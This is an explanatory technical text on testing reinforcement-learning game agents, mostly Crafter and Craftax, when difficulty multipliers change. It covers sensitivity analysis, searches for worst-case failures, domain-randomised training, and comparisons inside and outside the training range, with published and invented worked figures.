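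Estimating these indices takes many runs. A common procedure draws two separate samples of N combinations. For each setting, it copies the first sample and replaces that setting's values with those from the second. Half the average squared change in score between the first sample and the copy, divided by the variance of the score, estimates the setting's total index. With 12 settings, the two samples and 12 copies take 14N runs, or 14,000 for N = 1,000.

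Randomness within episodes inflates these estimates. Suppose single episodes have a standard deviation of 12, each run averages 30 of them, and the true average return has a variance of 25 across settings. Noise adds 144/30 = 4.8 to both the numerator and the denominator, so a setting with no effect would have an estimated total index of 4.8/29.8 = 0.16. Using the same worlds and random keys in every run removes this error for such a setting, because the paired episodes are then identical.

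### Published tests that combine changes

*LevDoom*, a benchmark built on the shooting game Doom, sets each difficulty level by how many changes to the game it combines. Tomilin, Dai and colleagues (2022) reported that several popular learning algorithms failed in the modified games and that higher levels were harder for them, as intended. The project page lists four scenarios with five levels each. In one of them, Defend the Center, the agent tries to survive for up to 2,100 frames as enemies approach.

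*DoomSuite*, a related software package, gives the exact combinations for that scenario:

| Level | Changes combined | Versions in the benchmark | Combinations possible with the seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | One | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | Two | 3 | 21 |
| 3 | Three | 3 | 35 |
| 4 | All in one | 1 | 1 |

The seven changes are faster enemies, flying enemies, blurred enemies, resized enemies, gore, mossy brick walls and stone walls. Only the faster enemies resemble a difficulty multiplier. According to *DoomSuite*, most of LevDoom's changes would not make the game harder for a person, so poor results are mainly evidence of weak vision.

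*Reinforcement Learning Module* documents the benchmark's own experiments, in which DQN, PPO and Rainbow (an extended version of DQN) trained on levels 0 and 1 and were tested on levels 2 to 4, with five training runs each. In Defend the Center, the agents had practised each change on its own before they met any combination. This directly tests whether separately learned skills work together, and a difficulty sweep could do the same by training on single multipliers and testing on pairs.

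The design is less suited to measuring interactions. For gore and mossy bricks, the benchmark includes the four settings the formula requires, which are the default game, each change alone and the two together. But the agents trained on all of these except the pair, so a bad result for the pair could come from an interaction or just from unfamiliarity. For the three triples, level 2 includes none of the necessary pairs. One triple, for example, combines faster enemies, resized enemies and gore, but no two of these changes appear as a pair at level 2.

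A missing condition causes a similar problem in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Its agents search for a goal in a grid of caves, where moss helps them find the way and stepping into lava ends the episode. One set of test levels has a third of the usual moss, and another has a third of the moss and three times the lava. No set has extra lava with the usual moss, which a two-by-two design would include, so the tests can't show whether lava is more dangerous to an agent with fewer clues. The evaluation also pools the two sets into one score.

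Other games control several settings with a single number. *Reinforcement Learning for High-Level Strategic Control in Tower Defense Games* (2024) tested agents in Plants vs. Zombies, where one difficulty value affects the composition, strength and health of each wave of enemies. The agents trained at 100,000 and played at values from 0 to 200,000, and the game is almost impossible to beat at the highest value. Because a sweep like this raises the settings together, it tests enemies that have both more health and more strength, which a one-at-a-time sweep never does. But it can't show which change makes the agents perform worse, and it never tests many weak enemies or a few very strong ones.

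### Searching for the worst combination

Sampling designs spread runs evenly across combinations of settings, so they waste most of the runs if the agent fails in only a small region. A search uses earlier results to decide which combinations to test next.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, developed an early method of this kind for finding rare, catastrophic failures. They tested a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The method searched over track shapes for the car and starting poses for the humanoid. Random testing was impractically slow for the humanoid because a typical agent, after training for 300,000 episodes, fell only about once in 110,000.

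Because there were so few failures to learn from, Uesato and colleagues used records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The search then drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

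| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The figures are medians over five agents. For the typical agent, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes in driving and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid. Replaying the starting poses that had caused falls in training took a median of 10,000 episodes, so part of the gain came from the predictor and not just from reusing old failures.

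The method depends on weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. This assumption is riskier in Crafter, where an early version of an agent may die because it never learned to drink, while the final version dies only when tough zombies arrive in large numbers. Training at the nominal setting also produces no records of play at other multipliers, so the tester would first have to run the earlier checkpoints on a sample of combinations of settings.

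As in a sweep of one multiplier, searching for the largest gap between the agent's return and the best achievable return is more informative than searching for the lowest score. Mitsides and colleagues point out that computing this gap exactly is infeasible in complex games because it requires the optimal policy. To choose practice levels, they instead use a score called learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest at a 50% success rate and zero on impossible levels, so it would keep a search away from impossible settings. But it is also zero at the settings where the agent is most brittle, those where it always fails and a specialist always succeeds.

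A practical compromise for a difficulty sweep is to search with a cheap reference and check the result with an expensive one:

1. Set limits for each multiplier, and exclude combinations that make progress impossible.
2. Test the agent and one or two other trained agents on about 200 Latin hypercube combinations.
3. Fit a simple model that predicts the tested agent's gap to the best of the others, and add runs where the predicted gap is largest.
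4. Repeat the worst few combinations on new worlds.
5. Return one multiplier at a time to 1, keeping each change that doesn't rescue the agent.
6. Train specialists for the combination that remains.

Repeating the worst cases matters because the lowest of many noisy scores is low partly by chance. With 30 episodes per run and a standard deviation of 12, each average has a standard error of 2.2. If the agent were equally good at all 200 combinations, the lowest average would still be about six points below the true value.

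Testers can find out which changes cause a failure by removing them one by one. A search might find that an agent dies with 12 altered settings, nine of which make no difference. In the fight example, returning any one of the three remaining multipliers to 1 would let healing keep up, so the failure needs all three.

A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence than one that finds a failure, because it may have started in the wrong places or followed a poor predictor. Random testing at least gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If an agent completes 1,024 randomly drawn episodes without failing, the rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for the distribution that produced those episodes.

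### Average over plausible settings or worst case over allowed ones

The average and the worst case can rank two agents differently. Write p for a distribution of plausible settings and M for the set of allowed ones. The two measures are

average = E[J(π, m)], with m drawn from p

worst case = the lowest J(π, m) for any m in M

Suppose an agent scores 36 in 63 of 64 equally likely combinations of settings and 4 in the other, for an average of 35.5. A second agent that scores 33 in every combination has a lower average but a far better worst case. The first agent will usually do better if the game draws its settings at random, but the second is safer if players choose them from a menu, because some players may pick the bad combination every time.

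The worst case depends on the tester's choice of M, and the average depends on the choice of p. Raising the maximum multiplier in M from 2 to 8 can lower the worst-case score but cannot raise it, and a wide enough M will include settings where every agent scores close to zero. If p draws 12 multipliers independently, the dangerous ones will rarely all be high together, but a game's "hard" mode raises them together. A tester who expects players to use such a mode should give it its own probability in p.

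Testers can still use runs from a search to estimate an average if they correct for how the search chose them. Uesato and colleagues weighted each result by the probability of its starting conditions in the original distribution, divided by the probability that the search would pick them. If a search tests a dangerous combination 20 times as often as it would normally occur, each failure there counts as one twentieth of a failure. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the search has some chance of testing every setting where the agent can fail. A search that runs only the combinations predicted to be worst doesn't meet this condition, so the tester also has to include some randomly chosen ones.

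## Training on randomised settings and checking the result

Training can also aim to maximise average performance over plausible settings or worst-case performance over allowed ones. An agent trained on many settings may still play well after changes that cause an agent trained only on the original game to fail. It may also play the original game worse, so the tester has to measure both effects.

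### Average and worst-case training

For a game with multipliers, domain randomisation draws m from a distribution p before each episode and otherwise trains the agent as usual, with an algorithm such as PPO. The goal is the policy with the highest average return over the draws:

maximise E[J(π, m)] over π, with m drawn from p

Worst-case training has a different goal:

maximise, over π, the lowest J(π, m) for any m in M

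The two goals can favour different policies. Here are two invented ones, with M containing damage multipliers on both sides of 1:

| Policy | Return when damage is below 1 | Return when damage is above 1 | Average if a third of episodes are below 1 | Average if half are below 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 20 | 10 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 10 |
| Cautious | 15 | 14 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14 |

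Worst-case training selects the cautious policy, while training on the average selects whichever policy does better on average for the given p. Here, a modest change in p is enough to reverse the second choice.

The worst setting in a game is often easy to identify. If more damage and more zombies lower every policy's return, the worst setting is the one with every multiplier at its harshest. Maximising the worst-case return then means training an agent specifically for that setting, and the agent does not need to practise the original game. This approach is more useful when nobody knows in advance which setting is worst.

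*RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of robust training methods for robots, includes both approaches. Its worst-case method, RARL, trains a second program to lower the robot's return by pushing the robot with limited force, and the two take turns learning. In a game, the second program could choose the multipliers within set limits.

EPOpt is a compromise between the two goals. In the version that Packer and colleagues tested, the agent plays 100 episodes at different settings and, after an initial period of learning from all of them, learns only from the ten with the lowest returns. With PPO, EPOpt raised the success rate inside the training range from 71% to 85%. With A2C, it mostly failed to learn and succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 77% for A2C alone. Even with PPO, it did worse than PPO alone on the three tasks where the agent picks from a short list of actions, as it does in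 Crafter. Ordinary training on random settings is therefore the better starting point for a game like Crafter.

### Choosing the distribution

Suppose the damage multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 2. A uniform draw gives intervals of equal width the same chance. The interval from 1 to 2 is twice as wide as the one from 0.5 to 1, so two thirds of the episodes are harder than the original game:

(2 − 1) / (2 − 0.5) = 2/3

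A log-uniform draw of a multiplier m between 0.5 and 2 sets m = 2^u, where u is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Ranges that span equal ratios are equally likely, so about half the episodes have a multiplier below 1 and half have one above it.

A third option is a triangular distribution, which makes values near its peak the most likely. *Player-1* (2026), a paper on learning to play games from synthetic experience, uses one that peaks at the original value to vary how strongly a game responds to the player's controls.

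| Distribution between 0.5 and 2 | Share above 1 | Share between 0.8 and 1.25 | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 67% | 30% | 1.25 |
| Log-uniform | 50% | 32% | 1.08 |
| Triangular, peak at 1 | 67% | about 50% | 1.17 |

The triangular draw gives more practice near the original game, but it is as lopsided as the uniform one.

Designers can easily choose a lopsided range by accident. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplied the stiffness and damping of a robot's joints by a uniform draw between 0.3 and 3. About 74% of such draws are above 1, compared with 48% for a log-uniform draw over the same range. A range that looks symmetrical can therefore give unbalanced practice, though a designer may have good reason to favour one end.

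Another problem with randomising many settings at once is that the agent hardly ever sees anything like the original game. If MiniCraftax's nine multipliers are each drawn independently from a log-uniform distribution between 0.5 and 2, all nine fall between 0.8 and 1.25 in only about one episode in 27,000. A simple remedy is to reserve a share of training for the original settings. Mitsides and colleagues gave standard Craftax 20% of every training update, although their other levels were not drawn at random.

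Drawing each setting independently also produces strange combinations, such as large numbers of zombies that do very little damage. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that practising on implausible combinations can teach a policy the wrong lessons, and recommends ranges that account for how the parameters depend on one another. For a game with easy and hard modes, the trainer could draw one overall difficulty per episode and then vary each multiplier slightly around it.

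How often the trainer redraws the settings also matters. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation* draws joint stiffness and damping once for each parallel simulation and keeps them throughout training. Drawing settings once per game would give an agent 1,024 combinations if 1,024 games ran in parallel, as in the Craftax experiments of Mitsides and colleagues. Redrawing them every episode would give it about a million combinations over two billion steps, if each episode lasted 2,000 steps.

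When each setting comes up in the same number of episodes, an agent gets more practice at the settings where it survives longer. If it survives 3,000 steps at half damage and 1,000 at double damage, three quarters of its experience across the two comes from the easier setting. A training log should therefore record steps as well as episodes at each setting.

### When the agent can't see the settings

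An agent that can't tell which setting it is in has to choose one way of playing for all of them. Suppose fighting the first zombie, instead of running away, gains 3 points at half damage and loses 5 at double damage, and each setting comes up in half the episodes.

| Agent | Gain at half damage | Gain at double damage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fights | 3 | −5 | −1 |
| Always runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
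| Sees the multiplier and fights only at half damage | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Takes one blow to find out, at a cost of 0.5 points, then decides | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Without the multiplier or a memory, the agent does best by always running. If fighting would gain a point at normal damage, the agent will miss that point in the original game too, because it can't tell that the zombies are at their ordinary strength. This caution is the right response to its training, so it doesn't mean the agent failed to learn. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes the same effect in robots. A policy trained on widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe across the whole range and so behave conservatively even on the nominal robot.

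Showing the agent its multipliers removes the need for this compromise, but someone then has to supply the right numbers during the test. That is easy in a planned sweep but may be impossible after an unannounced change to the game.

Memory lets the agent work out the setting as it plays. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a network with memory on a very wide range of simulated physics. The researchers hypothesised that, with enough variations, a network can't memorise a separate solution for each one, so it learns to adjust to the current one as it goes.

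Memory can also make training harder. Packer and colleagues tested RL², a method that keeps the agent's memory across two episodes at the same setting so that it can use what it learned in the first during the second. The A2C version succeeded in 46% of episodes even when it trained and tested on the default tasks, compared with 78% for ordinary A2C without memory. One exception was balancing a pendulum, where it succeeded almost every time inside the training range and scored 82% on their measure of performance outside it.

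The trainer can also give hidden information to the value network, which predicts future reward during training. Danesh and colleagues explain that a value estimate trained over random parameters approximates an average over them. If the same position is worth 12 points at half damage and 4 at double damage, the estimate may be 8, which is wrong in both cases. Giving the value network the multipliers would let it predict each case separately. The agent doesn't use this network after training, so it would still have to play the test without seeing m. In the Rubik's Cube project, the value network similarly received exact simulator measurements that the policy didn't.

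### Dota 2 and CodeCraft

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI (2018) describes an early agent for a one-against-one version that defeated scripted opponents but played poorly against people. Its developers then randomised the units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent began beating people. Later, when a test player was beating it consistently, the developers increased the randomisation and the player started to lose.

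This sequence suggests that randomisation helped, but the agent also got more training. A second agent given the same amount of training without randomisation would have shown how much of the improvement came from the random settings.

The team's later agent, OpenAI Five, played the full five-against-five game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists what the agent's developers varied, including each hero's starting gold, armour, speed and rate of healing. They also randomised the health of Roshan, a powerful creature that early agents could not defeat. If Roshan had always had full health, the agent would have learned never to approach it. Because the developers drew its health between zero and the full value, Roshan was sometimes weak enough to kill, and the agent could learn that the fight was worthwhile.

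As a multiplier, that range runs from 0 to 1. Training on it makes the game easier to explore but gives the agent no practice against a tougher Roshan, so there is little reason to expect the agent to succeed at a multiplier of 2.

OpenAI ran a controlled test of only one of these randomisations, which assigned heroes to random parts of the map and penalised them for leaving, and found little benefit. In another experiment, training with 80 possible heroes instead of 17 made early learning about 20% slower, even though the tests used only the smallest set of heroes. That slowdown is modest, but the experiment did not cover later training.

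CodeCraft provides better evidence because its developer switched individual randomisations off. In this strategy game, each player starts with a large drone called the mothership, gathers minerals, builds drones and tries to eliminate the other side. In *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Winter trained agents with random map sizes, drone costs and mothership damage.

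When an agent built one kind of drone too often, that kind automatically became more expensive, and neglected kinds became cheaper. A second adjustment pulled all costs back towards their normal values and grew relatively stronger as training went on. The agent could see the current cost multipliers, so it could take advantage of a cheap drone without assuming it would always be cheap.

Costs in CodeCraft are whole numbers, so Winter rounded them at random. A cost of 3.7, for example, became 3 in 30% of purchases and 4 in 70%. The same method could allow gradual changes to a rule in another game that otherwise changes only in whole steps.

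Most of the comparisons used eight training runs per version and tested the agents in the standard game against two scripted opponents and two earlier agents:

| Randomisation | Effect on performance in the standard game |
|---|---|
| Self-adjusting drone costs | Large improvement |
| Map size, starting small and growing | Some improvement |
| Mothership damage, combined with any other randomisation | Slightly harmful or unnecessary |

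Without the self-adjusting costs, agents did about as well against weak opponents but much worse against the strongest earlier agent, which could counter the mix of drones they had settled on. Winter didn't retune the training for each version, which favours the full method. Even so, randomising mothership damage made the results worse, which shows that more randomisation isn't always better.

The cost and damage multipliers moved back towards 1 during training, and all the final tests used normal rules. The experiment therefore shows that randomisation can help an agent find better strategies for the original game, but not how the agent would perform if drones cost twice as much.

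One scripted opponent, Destroyer, did provide a small test of unfamiliar conditions, because it builds a very large drone that the agents had never met in training. The agents usually won only about 70% of games against Destroyer, compared with 90% to 98% against another scripted player, Replicator. They handled the drone imperfectly, although many of their losses came from finding minerals too late.

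### Adjusting the difficulty during training

Starting with a wide range of settings may give the agent thousands of episodes it cannot learn from. An early alternative was to let the agent's results set the difficulty. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on four arcade-style games with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. The setting started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss.

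They compared this method with training at difficulty 1 throughout, then tested both groups of agents on new levels at difficulty 1:

| Game | Adjusted difficulty | Always difficulty 1 | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 0.57 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Zelda, after 60 million steps | 4.28 | 3.56 | 6.87 |
| Zelda, after 100 million steps | 4.51 | 4.38 | 6.87 |
| Boulderdash | 4.86 | 8.32 | 29.80 |
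| Solarfox | 21.40 | 32.43 | 51.83 |

In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents that always trained on the hardest levels learned nothing, while the others won 57% of their games. In Boulderdash, the adjusted difficulty stalled at about 0.2, so the agents never practised on hard levels. Difficulty can stall because the rule stops raising it once the agent loses as often as it wins, even if the agent would learn something useful from harder levels.

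Success on the generated levels didn't always carry over to other levels either. The Frogs agents that won 57% of the hardest generated levels won none of the five levels designed by people.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* introduced a more elaborate method called automatic domain randomisation, which adjusts a separate range for every setting. Each range starts as a single value, the nominal one, and the program then repeats these steps:

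1. Pick one setting at random and one end of its range.
2. Fix the setting at that end, draw the other settings from their current ranges, and run the agent.
3. Store the result with earlier results for that end of the range.
4. When there are enough results, take their average. If it reaches an upper threshold, move that end of the range outwards by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move the end back inwards. Otherwise leave it where it is.

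Between these checks, the agent also trains on settings drawn from the whole of the current ranges.

Suppose a Crafter agent is training on damage multipliers between 0.8 and 1.25, with thresholds of 8 and 15 points. If the agent averages 17 points at 1.25, the upper end of the range might move to 1.4, and if it averages 6, the upper end might move back to 1.1.

These thresholds apply to the score, so the range stops growing when the agent scores too low, whether the agent is weak or nobody could do better. This is sensible during training, but the final range doesn't measure robustness. Two training runs can also finish with different ranges, so a fair comparison has to test both agents on the same list of settings.

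A fixed schedule is the simplest way to avoid that complication. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) trains its robot without random pushes for 2,000 iterations, then raises the maximum force steadily to 20 newtons over the next 8,000. The schedule may get harder too quickly for a slow learner, but it gives every agent the same exposure.

### Levels written by a language model

Mitsides and colleagues instead used a language model to write new practice levels for Craftax based on how well the agent was doing. The model could set the starting state, the goal and the mechanics, including the difficulty multipliers. One level might give the agent useful equipment and fewer zombies, and a later version might take the equipment away.

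They removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The full method and ordinary training had eight runs each, and the other versions had five:

| Version | Average return in standard Craftax |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| New levels build on a randomly chosen earlier level | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model | 44.38 |
| Language model chooses only the goals | 42.82 |
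| Ordinary training | 41.59 |
| Language model receives no feedback on the agent | 41.12 |

Choosing only the goals lost most of the improvement, so the changes to mechanics and starting states were important. But this version removed both changes together, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the multipliers. An agent that starts with a sword and a pickaxe may learn about later parts of the game even if every multiplier stays at 1.

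The version without feedback is more informative about domain randomisation. Its language model could still change mechanics, starting states and goals, but had no information about what the agent could already do. This version did no better than ordinary training, so variety alone didn't help in this experiment. However, levels written by a language model aren't random draws, and a well-chosen distribution of multipliers might do better or worse.

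The study's domain-randomisation baseline can't settle this question because it varied only the world seeds. The final test for every method also used the original game, so the score of 48.55 shows better play at the nominal setting but doesn't measure performance when zombies do twice as much damage.

The same agents would be good candidates for a difficulty sweep, but their varied practice may not have prepared them for harsher rules. None of the four starting levels raised hunger, monster damage or spawn rates above normal, and most lowered at least one. The language model later wrote levels with more monsters, so a tester would need to log the multipliers used in training before deciding which tests fell inside the agent's training range.

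*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* asks a language model which of 256 goals in Craftax are likely to help an agent learn others, and combines the answers with the agent's recent progress. The gains were largest when the agent was training for one particular goal. Like most research on choosing practice levels, this work aims to speed up learning, and an agent that learns faster isn't necessarily more robust to changed rules.

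### A measured gain from random multipliers

A robotics experiment comes closer to the comparison a game tester needs. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated drone to balance an upright pendulum. They trained one policy with fixed physical parameters. For the other, they multiplied the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times by separate random values between 0.9 and 1.1, redrawn every ten episodes.

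They then tested both policies on 1,000 episodes with random parameters:

| Policy | Average return during training | Average return in the randomised test | Standard deviation in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 427.98 | 439.89 | 175.97 |
| Random parameters | 398.45 | 642.97 | 232.07 |

The randomised policy scored 203 points (46%) more in the test. With 1,000 episodes for each policy, the standard error of this difference is about 9 points, so chance variation between episodes can't explain it. But Haridevan and colleagues describe only one policy of each kind, and another pair of training runs might give a different result.

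The randomised policy may have scored higher because it was better at balancing pendulums in general, rather than more robust. The fixed policy's score didn't fall between training and testing, so there was no visible drop for randomisation to prevent. Packer and colleagues found that agents trained on random versions of a task sometimes beat agents trained on the default version, even when both were tested on the default, and suggested that variation can stabilise training. Testing both drone policies with every multiplier set to 1 would separate the two explanations. If the randomised policy also led by 200 points there, its advantage would be general skill.

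The test used the same ±10% range as the training, so it doesn't show what would happen at 20%. That range is also narrow for a difficulty sweep. In Craftax, raising zombie damage by 10% doesn't change the number of blows needed to kill a healthy player.

### Testing inside and outside the range

To measure the effect of randomised training, the tester needs a second agent trained only on the original game. Both agents should use the same algorithm, network and number of training steps, and each should be trained several times. Each should also be tuned separately, as in the experiments of Packer and colleagues, because a learning rate that suits one fixed game may not suit a varied one.

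Suppose the randomised agent trained in Crafter with log-uniform multipliers between 0.5 and 2 for zombie damage and zombie spawns. The trainer left out every draw in which both exceeded 1.5, which is only about 4% of them. The tester can then run four tests on the same worlds for both agents. The returns are invented:

| Test | Settings | Trained on the original game | Trained on random settings | Difference |
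|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Both multipliers at 1 | 20.0 | 19.2 | −0.8 |
| Inside the range | New draws from the training distribution | 15.5 | 17.5 | +2.0 |
| Held-out combinations | Both multipliers between 1.5 and 2 | 8.0 | 12.0 | +4.0 |
| Outside the range | Both multipliers at 3 | 5.0 | 5.2 | +0.2 |

Randomised training lowers this agent's score by 0.8 points in the original game and raises it by two points across the range of settings used in training. It also improves the score on combinations held out of training. The agent had trained on high damage and high spawn rates separately, so this gain suggests that it can also handle them together. At a multiplier of 3, the advantage almost disappears. Training other agents only at that multiplier would show whether this agent is failing there or the game has become too hard for any agent to score much higher.

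Held-out combinations have to be excluded from training entirely. If they made up 4% of a million training episodes, the agent would have 40,000 chances to practise them.

A value just outside the training range may not test anything new. At a damage multiplier of 2.2, a player at full health still dies on the third zombie hit, as at 2. At 3, the player dies on the second hit, which the agent has never experienced from full health while awake and unarmoured.

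Packer and colleagues call success inside the training range interpolation and success beyond it extrapolation. For the pendulum task, their random version drew length and mass between 0.75 and 1.25 times the default. The extreme version drew both from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 1.25 to 1.5. These are success rates averaged over all six of their tasks, with five runs each:

| Method, without memory | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
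|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85% | 85% | 59% |

Agents trained on random settings did fairly well on new draws from the same range, without any special method. Results beyond the range were worse and varied greatly between tasks. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, PPO scored 86% on the default version, 40% for interpolation and 10% for extrapolation.

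The extrapolation column doesn't isolate the effect of randomised training, because it is a geometric mean of three success rates and two of them come from agents trained only on the default version. A tester can judge whether training on random settings helps outside the training range by comparing the randomised and ordinary agents directly on the extreme version. That version also moves every parameter outside its range at once, so the tester can't tell which one causes a failure. In Crafter, the tester could add runs with damage at 3 and spawns at 1, and runs with damage at 1 and spawns at 3.

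Recent work doesn't always include these tests. *CrossBFM* (2026), which trains a shared controller for different humanoid robots, randomises their mass, friction and motor strength during training but turns the randomisation off for evaluation. Its scores therefore measure nominal performance, not how well the controller tolerates the variations it trained on. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends testing on both the nominal setting and held-out settings.

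If varied practice slows learning, as it did in Dota 2, the randomised agent may make up its 0.8-point loss at the nominal setting with more training. Comparing the agents again after twice as many steps would show whether the loss is shrinking. If it isn't, the agent may be playing cautiously because it can't see the settings, and the tester could try giving it a memory or showing it the multipliers.

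Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how people will use the agent. Suppose a share q of its games will use the original rules and the rest will come from the training range. Randomised training has the higher average when

2.0 × (1 − q) > 0.8 × q

which holds for q below about 71%. A studio that expects nine games in ten to use the original rules would do better with the ordinary agent, unless failures at the harder settings matter more to it than the average.
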